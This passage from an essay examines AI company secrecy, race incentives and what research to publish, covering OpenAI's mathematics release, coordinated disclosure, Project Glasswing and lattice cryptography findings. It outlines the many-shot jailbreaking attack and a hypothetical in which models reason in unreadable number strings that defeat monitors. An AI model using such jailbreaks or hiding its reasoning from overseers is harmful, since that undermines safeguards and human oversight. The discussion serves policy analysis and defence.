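When luck matters a lot, cutting corners does little to help a state win, so both states take more precautions. The effect is especially large when skills are public. Two states that know they are equally skilled would take reckless risks if a small advantage decided the race, but they have little reason to if it hardly changes the odds. When skills are private, much of the danger comes from weak states that think they are behind, and these states become careful more slowly as luck matters more. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum skill of 1.44,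 public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the cold war. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force already believed that it was far behind, and America hurried to build long-range missiles of its own. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Reliable information might have prevented that race, but it started another when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957. President Eisenhower had not been treating the American satellite programme as urgent, but after Sputnik he gave it priority, and the United States launched a satellite about four months later. These cases show that both effects are possible,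 but they don't test the model, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

It isn't clear how much luck matters in the AI race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to matter most in the early stages of a technology, and in 2023 they cited experts who thought human-level AI was still decades away. Progress since then has been much faster than that forecast implied. Companies can also predict some of the gains from extra computing power, which suggests that the race now depends less on luck and that news of a close rival could be dangerous. But a company that is behind may still overtake the leader through an unexpected discovery.

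Their model also allows losers to cause disasters, which is realistic for AI, since a company can have a serious accident without being in the lead. This makes the race more dangerous whether skills are public or private, because each competitor benefits less from its own caution.

The argument so far has assumed that each competitor makes one choice and can't change it. Real companies can watch each other and change course, which gives a stronger argument for openness. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei said he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two companies that would each rather stop if the other did. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends at a definite point. If they find out too slowly,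 neither wants to stop first, and both may continue until there is a disaster. But finding out faster can also backfire when companies only partly trust each other, because each may decide to wait until it has seen the other stop.

In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), companies can slow down and speed up again. The safety of the technology improves at a steady rate, g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. There is no risk as long as the most advanced AI model stays within what safety research can handle. Companies can agree to advance at rate g, but each can see only the models that the other has released. If models stay hidden for time L before release, a company that cheats can build a lead of L × (1 − g) before its rival notices. If g is one half and the delay is two months, that lead equals one month of progress at full speed.

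In this model, companies race when the danger is low, no matter how much they can see of each other's progress. When the danger is very high, they can hold back even if they see that progress only after a long delay. In between, they can keep to a slower pace only if the delay is short enough. Secrecy gives these companies a reason to hurry, because none of them can tell whether the others are keeping to the agreement. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before release, for example through an evaluator such as METR working inside the company.

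Sharing knowledge might even persuade competitors to hold back. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a deal in which a competitor that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader gives it other discoveries in return. Similarly, many countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear power.

### What rivals already know

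Keeping quiet can prevent a race only if rivals don't find out anyway. Bostrom mentions that companies learn from competitors by observing how they work, taking their products apart and hiring their staff. AI companies can do all three. A rival can query a released model millions of times, and an engineer who changes jobs still knows which experiments failed. Once OpenAI's Sottiaux had written publicly about the benefits of using Astra before its release, competitors could tell how valuable an internal model could be without reading a risk report.

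Amodei says he deliberately uses recruitment to spread information about safety practices. When candidates choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He uses this as evidence for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible, but concedes that Anthropic's lead "accelerates the field".

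The public has hardly any of these sources. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is also likely to make companies and governments more secretive, which makes the risks harder to debate. The race models, in which news reaches only the competitors, don't include this harm. In reality, the same news could lead a government to set safety rules for all the competitors.

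Rivals don't learn everything, though. They might learn from a leak that Anthropic's research has sped up but not how, and a rumour is less convincing than a figure that METR has confirmed. Secrecy can therefore protect a training method for some time, and delaying its publication could preserve part of the company's lead. Secrecy probably does much less to hide the fact that progress is fast, which is what the public most needs to know.

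### Whether rivals have actually hurried

The models show how news could make a race more or less dangerous, but not how AI companies respond to it. The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment on ordinary people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 participants who played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but raised the chance of a setback for a player who went on to win or tie.

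The odds that a player would choose the unsafe move were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it, and players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead. This fits the fear that people cut corners when they see a rival pulling away. But players were also more likely to switch to the safe move after the opponent had played safely. These results come from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after the data failed to support their preregistered predictions. Players could always see what their opponents had done, so the experiment can't show whether hiding those moves would have made them play more safely.

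When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI would bring some of its own releases forward. Supporters of secrecy fear this reaction, so the episode is some evidence for their case. However, Altman was responding to a model that anyone could download, and a company can't hide a product that it wants people to use.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei told everyone, including his competitors, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported his call to slow down. This is mild evidence against the fear that such news makes rivals speed up, but the essay paired the news with a proposal for restraint, so their response doesn't show how rivals react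 to the news alone. They could also voice support without changing their own budgets. Karpf pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. Competitors that were behind had an obvious reason to want the leader to slow down.

Companies may also race for reasons that have little to do with news of each other's progress. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of work. In the model, once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect building it to do them more harm than good. Hiding one company's progress in such a market would not remove the main incentive to race.

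A better test would use announcements that revealed progress without releasing a product, such as OpenAI's September figures on how much AI was doing in its research, or Anthropic's November warning to investors. Researchers could check whether rivals then ordered more computing power, moved their launch dates or spent fewer days on safety testing than they had planned. They would have to account for the fact that every company was already speeding up. Only the companies, or evaluators working inside them, could make this comparison, because the plans and testing records are privileged information. Nobody appears to have published one. If rivals cut their testing soon after an announcement, the case for secrecy would become much stronger. If they had changed their plans some weeks before it, they had probably already heard the news.

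## Which research findings companies should publish

Anyone can read a paper the day it is published and keep a copy, including rivals, criminals, students and regulators. Later AI models may learn from it too, since developers train them on text from the internet.

Withdrawing a paper does little to undo this. In May 2025 a journal published a study that found ChatGPT had "large positive" effects on students' performance. Other authors had cited it hundreds of times before the publisher retracted it, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. In a test described in an article in the AI Incident Database, researchers asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted medical papers. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three.

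But publication also lets scientists check each other's claims, which is one reason Cotra wants more of it. A reader with no stake in the result may spot a mistake that the researchers' colleagues missed, or repeat the experiment and get a different answer.

### Four kinds of finding

A company's claim to a trade secret is strongest for methods that make models more capable. Publishing these methods helps outside scientists and small companies, but it helps rival developers most.

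Results about dangerous abilities are different because the people at risk may need to know them. A company can often publish the result without the transcripts. For example, it could report that its model can guide an untrained person through most of the steps of growing a virus. But even the result alone can be an information hazard.

Safety methods include ways to train models to behave well and to detect when they don't. If one company finds a better way to detect when a model is lying, everybody is safer if competitors use the method too. The company loses little competitive advantage by sharing it, unless the method also improves its products.

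The fourth kind of finding embarrasses the company. Suppose it learns that people who rely on its chatbot for a year get worse at their jobs, or that its model deceives users more often than a rival's. This information wouldn't help competitors build anything or give criminals a weapon. The company will have little wish to publish such findings, but the public has a particularly good claim to them because secrecy mainly benefits the company.

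### How the norms changed

AI researchers in the 2010s published most of their work, often with the code. In 2017 Google researchers published a paper describing the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. OpenAI then built its GPT models on that design.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom asked which kinds of openness were good for the world. He expected openness to do mostly good in the short term. In the longer term, he thought sharing safety measures and goals still looked helpful, but sharing source code and scientific advances could bring competitors so close together that none could slow down for safety without falling behind. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its 2018 charter. It expected to publish less of its research because of safety and security concerns, but to put more weight on sharing its work on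 safety, policy and standards.

In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs. It released only the smallest of four versions because it feared that people would use the largest to produce spam and fake news. It released bigger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already built and released their own copy with about $50,000 of computing, so the delay kept a model of this size out of public hands for about six months. It is hard to tell whether OpenAI had exaggerated the danger or whether GPT-2 was not good enough to be of much use to spammers.

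Many people defended publication by comparing AI with computer security, where announcing a flaw usually gets it repaired. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe questioned the comparison in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more depends, they argued, on several things:

- whether attackers would have got the knowledge anyway
- how well each side can understand and use it
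- how much effort defenders will put into finding a solution
- whether a good solution exists
- how hard it is to spread the solution to everyone who needs it.

Software makers can fix a flaw by sending every customer an update, but if a paper explains how to generate convincing messages that seem to come from people's relatives, no similar update can protect those people from being deceived. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers couldn't assume publication favours defence just because it often does in computer security, though they did not conclude that researchers should stop publishing.

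In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, issued six recommendations in *Managing the Risks of AI Research*. It asked researchers to discuss the possible harms of their work in their papers, research leaders to consider those harms early in a project, and conferences and journals to review the risks of some papers separately from their scientific quality. The advice was meant for people who wanted to publish and needed to do so carefully, and it offered less guidance on what to do about a company that preferred to publish nothing.

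OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave test results and a long account of the model's risks, but left out the model's size, training data, hardware and training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications", and said it planned to share more details with outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against the scientific value of openness. It is hard for outsiders to tell which concern led to a particular omission, since withholding the same detail could both prevent misuse and protect OpenAI from competitors such as Google.

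OpenAI published most of the method for GPT-2 but withheld the model. It later sold access to GPT-4 without publishing the method. In October 2026, it published mathematical results but withheld both the model and the method behind them.

### Who decides inside a company

The Financial Times, citing seven current and former researchers, reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release papers that competitors could exploit or that showed its Gemini models in a bad light (Ars Technica, *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research*, 2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer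 papers for general use now" (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

Protecting trade secrets is a reason to hold back a paper that rivals could exploit, but not one that merely makes Gemini look bad. Reviewers at Google could tell the difference by imagining the same result about a competitor's model. If they would publish a finding that ChatGPT gives worse medical advice than Gemini, they can't claim that the same method makes the opposite finding too sensitive to publish.

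A six-month embargo also matters more than it used to. At Anthropic's recent pace, models improve in six months by nearly three times the gap between OpenAI's o1 and o3. If Google has been moving at a similar pace, a paper published after an embargo may describe models that Google's own staff have stopped using. The embargo therefore protects a lead fairly well, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check safety claims about current models.

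Small companies lose as well. In The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, warned that the restrictions would stifle innovation. In July 2026 Google DeepMind reportedly disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, its Nobel Prize-winning system for predicting the shapes of proteins. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* describes this as part of an overhaul of the company's research strategy. Google may end up doing less of the kind of research it used to share freely, but the overhaul doesn't show that the publication rules changed again.

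OpenAI has faced a dispute about embarrassing findings. In December 2025, WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four people who said the company had become hesitant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy. They said this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of its economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had left that September and then joined METR. In his farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

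OpenAI answered that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. After Cunningham left, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote in a memo that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*. OpenAI has since brought in outside economists, including Annie Liang of Northwestern University, to lead their own projects part-time.

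Kwon's point is reasonable as advice about what to work on next, but it doesn't justify withholding a finished study, because other people may be better placed to build the solution. Outside economists could help if they are free to publish whatever they find. The allegations came from anonymous people, who may have seen only some of the decisions. Judging who is right would require knowing which studies OpenAI began and what happened to them.

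*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss, Isobel Moure, Tim O'Reilly and Sruly Rosenblat, identified 1,178 papers about safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear once people are using them, such as bias. The paper found significant research gaps in areas including healthcare, finance, misinformation and addictive features.

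*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), by Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams, looked more narrowly at technical work on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents. It found 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. Both studies help identify neglected subjects, but they can count only what the companies released. If OpenAI has published nothing about addictive features, for example, it may have done no research on them, or it may have done some and not published it because it disliked the results.

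### How true studies can mislead

Suppose a company wants to know how its AI assistant affects the work of new accountants. It runs ten careful studies, each at a different firm. The accountants who use the assistant become more accurate at four firms and less accurate at the other six. The company publishes only the four favourable studies, and reports their methods and figures accurately.

Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the assistant generally helps and a 50% chance that it generally harms. Results vary from firm to firm, so suppose also that each study has a 70% chance of a favourable result if the assistant helps, and a 30% chance if it harms. Each favourable study then multiplies the reader's odds that the assistant helps by 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3, and each unfavourable study divides them by the same number.

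| What the reader sees (invented figures) | Odds that the assistant helps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The four favourable studies | 30 to 1 | 97% |
| All ten studies | 0.18 to 1 | 16% |
| The four favourable studies, and a note that the company ran ten and published every favourable one | 0.18 to 1 | 16% |

The reader who sees only the favourable studies becomes almost certain of something that is probably false. Peer reviewers could not have prevented this by checking the papers, because there is nothing wrong with them. The note in the last row fully corrects the reader's mistake, even though it gives no details of the other six studies, because the reader can work out that they went badly.

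This has happened with medicines. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) examined 74 trials that drug companies had registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. Anyone who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the regulator considered only 51% positive.

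Turner could work this out only because the regulator had a list of the trials. AI companies could keep a similar public list of their studies of jobs, education or mental health, and add each study before it starts. Announcing a study of accountants, for example, would reveal hardly any trade secrets. The list would not catch everything, because a company could look through its user data informally and register a study only once it knew the answer. But it would have let an outsider check the allegations about OpenAI's economists.

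### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

OpenAI began training a new internal model on 28 August 2026. Within about three weeks, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI announced this on 21 September but did not publish the other proofs until 6 October. Between those dates, a doctoral student working on an old problem had no way to know whether the model had already solved it.

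OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems in a public online repository. It did not release the model, but said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to do so responsibly.

A week earlier, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a group of nine mathematicians, had told companies how to publish such work. OpenAI had approached some of the members about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. They accept no payment from the companies. Hairer writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that members have signed nothing that limits what they can say in public "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements".

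AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), which drew on more than 600 replies from mathematicians, asks companies to publish results as soon as possible. Each result should come with the name of the model, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost. A company that releases many results at once should also say how it chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve. OpenAI followed some of this advice. It published the approximate number of problems it had tried and the average amount of computing per result, but gave the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for only ten of the proofs, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer point out in *On mass-produced math* (2026).

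### What outsiders could check

A mathematical proof is unusually easy to publish without the model that wrote it, because all the evidence is on the page and readers don't have to trust the author or repeat an experiment. About 45% of the manuscripts also came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. According to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), OpenAI counted 300 main results as fully formalised, meaning translated into Lean, out of the 719 manuscripts left after it withdrew three.

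Lean can show that a proof is correct, but a person still has to make sure that it proves the right thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone could easily write this in Lean for all "natural numbers". But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement would be false. Lean would accept the statement as well-formed but reject any attempted proof.

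The opposite mistake, a statement that is easier than the intended one, is more worrying because it may have a valid proof. Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main theorem. Xena expected the remaining checks to succeed, but as of November nobody had done them systematically.

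One of the most important results is simple to check. The model proved that the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers, has no zeros in the outer quarter of the strip where they had still been possible. (The next month, Anthropic's model proved the full Riemann hypothesis, that all of them lie on the centre line.) The Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition, and someone outside OpenAI repeated the check, according to Leech and colleagues.

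Other proofs take more work or equipment to check. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines of code. Xena describes an outsider's attempt to check the code, which ran out of memory and could be finished only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

More than half of the manuscripts had no complete computer check. According to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some of these might have problems and promised to fix them quickly. It withdrew three papers the day after the release. One contained a sign error that broke its argument, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, which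 Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. But errors can spread when so many papers are released together. For example, a 62-page proof that no algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release.

Outsiders could check much less about how the model had produced the proofs. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, and that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly that this cost $100 to $1,000 per result. Without access to the model, outsiders could not rerun a prompt to see whether it worked every time or only once in fifty attempts.

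The number of failures matters here for the same reason as in the accountant example. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372, or roughly 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI considered 63% of those 372 fully solved, which is about 6% of the total. They contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, presumably for a different set of problems. Both rates are extraordinary for problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but someone planning research around the model would want to know which rate to expect.

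OpenAI has not always said how many problems its models failed to solve. In February 2026 it ran an internal model on all ten problems in the First Proof challenge and published its attempts. Outside mathematicians had set the problems, so OpenAI couldn't leave out the ones that went badly. But when it published ten results from an unreleased version of its Astra model that summer, Willison (2026) noticed that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. OpenAI released Astra in September, so people could at least try it themselves.

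The 722 manuscripts therefore gave the public good evidence of the model's minimum abilities, because a company can't use marketing to fake a correct proof of a problem that experts had failed to solve. But a government can't learn from such a proof whether the same model can hack into a bank, nor can a rival's safety team learn whether it behaves well when nobody is watching.

AGMAI also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models, because this risks "creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". OpenAI replied in its announcement that it needs such tests to develop better tools for scientists. Another reason to keep testing is that otherwise nobody, including OpenAI, would know what the models could do. Giving outside mathematicians early access to these models would address AGMAI's worry and leave everyone better informed.

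The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's release of the results, writing that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) replied by imagining G. H. Hardy saying the same to Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught mathematician who sent him pages of new theorems. This is a convincing argument for publishing the results. But OpenAI released 722 papers in a day, far more than Ramanujan sent Hardy, and most of the work of understanding them falls on people outside the company. AGMAI wants the companies to help pay for that work, and OpenAI has promised to fund workshops and conferences.

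### Findings that help both safety and capability

A sensible starting point is for companies to publish safety work and withhold work that makes models more capable, as the line OpenAI drew in 2018 suggests. But many of the most important findings both improve safety and make models more capable.

In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which showed how to train an AI system by asking people which of two short clips of its behaviour they preferred. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such comparisons. The researchers were trying to solve a safety problem, which was how to teach systems goals that nobody could write down precisely. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models and found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was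 more than 100 times larger. It then used the method to build ChatGPT, whose success set off much of the present race between AI companies.

A reviewer applying the rule in 2017 would have published the paper, but might have held it back if they had foreseen ChatGPT. Withholding it would probably have delayed useful chatbots somewhat. It would also have kept outside researchers from studying the method's faults, such as its tendency to teach models to flatter people. The rule doesn't help reviewers weigh these effects against each other.

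Research on attacks against a model's safeguards is another mixed case. Anthropic's *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024) showed that a user could often get a model to answer dangerous questions by first filling the prompt with up to 256 invented examples of an assistant answering such questions. The paper was safety research, but anyone could also use it to carry out the attack. Anthropic told other developers in confidence before publishing, and reported that one defence had cut the attack's success rate in a test from 61% to 2%. By Shevlane and Dafoe's standards, the paper was a good candidate for publication, since attackers could have found the method themselves and the people able to fix the problem were few and easy to reach. Anthropic's 2026 papers on lattice cryptography, which contain both an attack and proofs of security, are harder to judge because so many systems would need repairs.

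Tests for dangerous abilities can also give away too much. If a company publishes every question it uses to test whether a model can help make a virus, the questions may show an attacker which steps are difficult. Future models may also learn the answers in training, which would spoil the test. To limit what it reveals, the WMDP benchmark (2024), a public test of more than 3,600 questions, covers knowledge close to the dangerous material and leaves out the most sensitive questions. Outsiders can therefore examine the test, but it measures the danger less directly.

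The rule also fails in the other direction, when a capability method affects safety. Suppose a company discovers that its models solve problems 20% more cheaply if they reason in strings of numbers instead of words. This is a trade secret, so under the rule the company would withhold it. But people often monitor models by reading their reasoning, and they could no longer do that with these models. The company could keep the method secret and still announce that its newest models don't reason in readable text. Rivals would learn that some such method works, which would be useful to them, but regulators and customers would learn that an important safeguard was gone.

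It is usually better for a company to decide separately whether to publish each part of a finding than to make one decision about the whole. For each part, the company can ask who could use it, how soon others would discover it, and whether anyone could repair the harm it might cause. The general result is often safe to publish even when the code, prompts or training details are not.

At present, a company's own staff normally make these judgements. They could easily label an embarrassing result as dangerous, since outsiders can't read it to check. As a safeguard, companies could let an independent evaluator read the papers they hold back for safety reasons. They could also publish each year how many papers they had delayed or refused to release, and why. Suppose Google DeepMind reported that it had held back 40 papers, 30 to protect its methods, six to prevent misuse and four because they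 made Gemini look bad. The report would reveal no secrets, and the company would probably find it hard to justify holding back the last four.

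## Whether early private warnings protect people

When an AI model finds a weakness in a system that other people depend on, a private warning may let someone repair it before any attacker learns of it. Until then, everyone else is exposed without knowing it. A private warning was the best option in the invented example of the water pumps, partly because the software's maker could fix the flaw. In 2026 AI companies privately warned of many flaws that a software maker could fix, but also of weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, which no single company can repair.

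### How coordinated disclosure works

Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can repair a weakness before telling the public, on an agreed timetable. Software companies and the people who look for flaws in their products have practised it for decades. It usually has five steps:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and judges how serious it is.
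3. The maker's engineers write and test a fix, and the two sides agree on a date.
4. The maker releases the fix and announces the flaw.
5. The finder publishes the technical details, often a few weeks later so that customers can install the fix first.

The finder normally sets a deadline too, because a maker that expects no publicity may leave a flaw unfixed for years. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If they release a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details. If attackers are already using the flaw, makers get only seven days. Since 2025, within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero has also announced which product is affected, without describing the flaw. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, generally allows 45 days.

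Publicity seems to make companies fix flaws faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan, Rahul Telang and colleagues found that once a flaw was public, the software's maker was about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. But fixes can attract attacks. An earlier study by Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Telang, *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), used records of attacks on decoy computers and found that when a maker fixed a flaw that had not been public, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed, so customers who install the fix late may be worse off than if it had not been released.

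A flaw is also hard to keep secret when many people have to help fix it. In June 2017 Google privately told chip makers about flaws, later named Meltdown and Spectre, that let programs read data they should not be able to see. The companies planned to announce the flaws on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux and began to work out the reason, so the companies had to publish six days early.

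### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by sharing Claude Mythos Preview, its model with strong hacking abilities, with selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. The programme, Project Glasswing, named as partners Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

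By then, Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a computer remotely.

Repairs were much slower. When Anthropic announced the project, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. Mozilla moved quickly, fixing 271 of them in the version of Firefox it released later that month. But by late May, open-source maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or 14%. Some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Many of the reports were only a few weeks old, so the share probably rose later. Still, a 90-day deadline is much harder to meet for two volunteers who maintain a program in the evenings than for Apple.

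Critics, including some European officials, complained that Anthropic had given the selected firms an advantage. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the named partners, and CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks compete with security companies that were not on the list. The complaint is weak when a partner repairs shared software, because a fix to Linux also protects JPMorgan's competitors. It is stronger when a partner uses the model on its own private systems, since nobody else benefits. Anthropic could have reduced the problem by prioritizing shared software or by letting in several competitors from each industry at once.

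Limiting access didn't keep everyone else out, either. Bloomberg reported that month that a few unauthorised people had got into Mythos through a contractor's systems.

### The lattice papers

Computers use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys over the internet and to sign software, so that a phone can check whether an update comes from Apple. Most public-key cryptography uses RSA or elliptic curves, which depend on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large enough quantum computer could solve these problems, though nobody has built one. NIST, the US standards agency, has published "post-quantum" standards to replace both methods. Two of these standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

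By November 2026, Anthropic's unreleased Claude models had helped it find a new quantum attack on some lattices used in cryptography. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that the company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, then published four papers on 30 November so that other researchers could check them. One paper contained the attack, and the other three increased confidence in a slower kind of lattice cryptography that may be harder to break.

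The outside review came from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack is important in theory because of how the number of steps it needs grows as the lattices get bigger. The standards use lattices made of algebraic blocks of size n. If an attack takes 2ⁿ steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2²⁵⁶ to 2⁵¹², which multiplies it by a 78-digit number. If the attack takes n^(log₂ n) steps, the same change raises the number from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, which multiplies it by only about 131,000. The number of steps in Anthropic's attack grows roughly like n^(log₂ n) as long as the number of blocks stays the same, so making the blocks bigger adds much less protection than cryptographers had believed.

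These simplified formulas leave out constants, which are enormous for the new attack. CIRG estimated that using it to break even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need vastly less computation but are still far from practical. The standards also get stronger by adding blocks while keeping n at 256, so the new attack's main advantage doesn't apply to them directly.

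The reviewers expected someone to improve the attack soon, but did not know whether it would ever threaten real systems. They recommended that organisations keep moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can, and combine methods based on different mathematics. They also asked AI companies to report what else they had tried, how hard they had tried, and which systems they had failed to break. This resembles AGMAI's request for the number of problems a model failed to solve. A cryptographer choosing between two standards would want to know that a strong model had spent a month on one of them without making progress.

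### The weaknesses that remain secret

Anthropic and OpenAI had separately told the US government about weaknesses in encryption. The public first heard about these on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies said the discoveries did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not name the companies or the methods.

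Many people assumed that the agencies meant the lattice attack that Anthropic had published two days earlier. On 3 December, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms, was valid, and was "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

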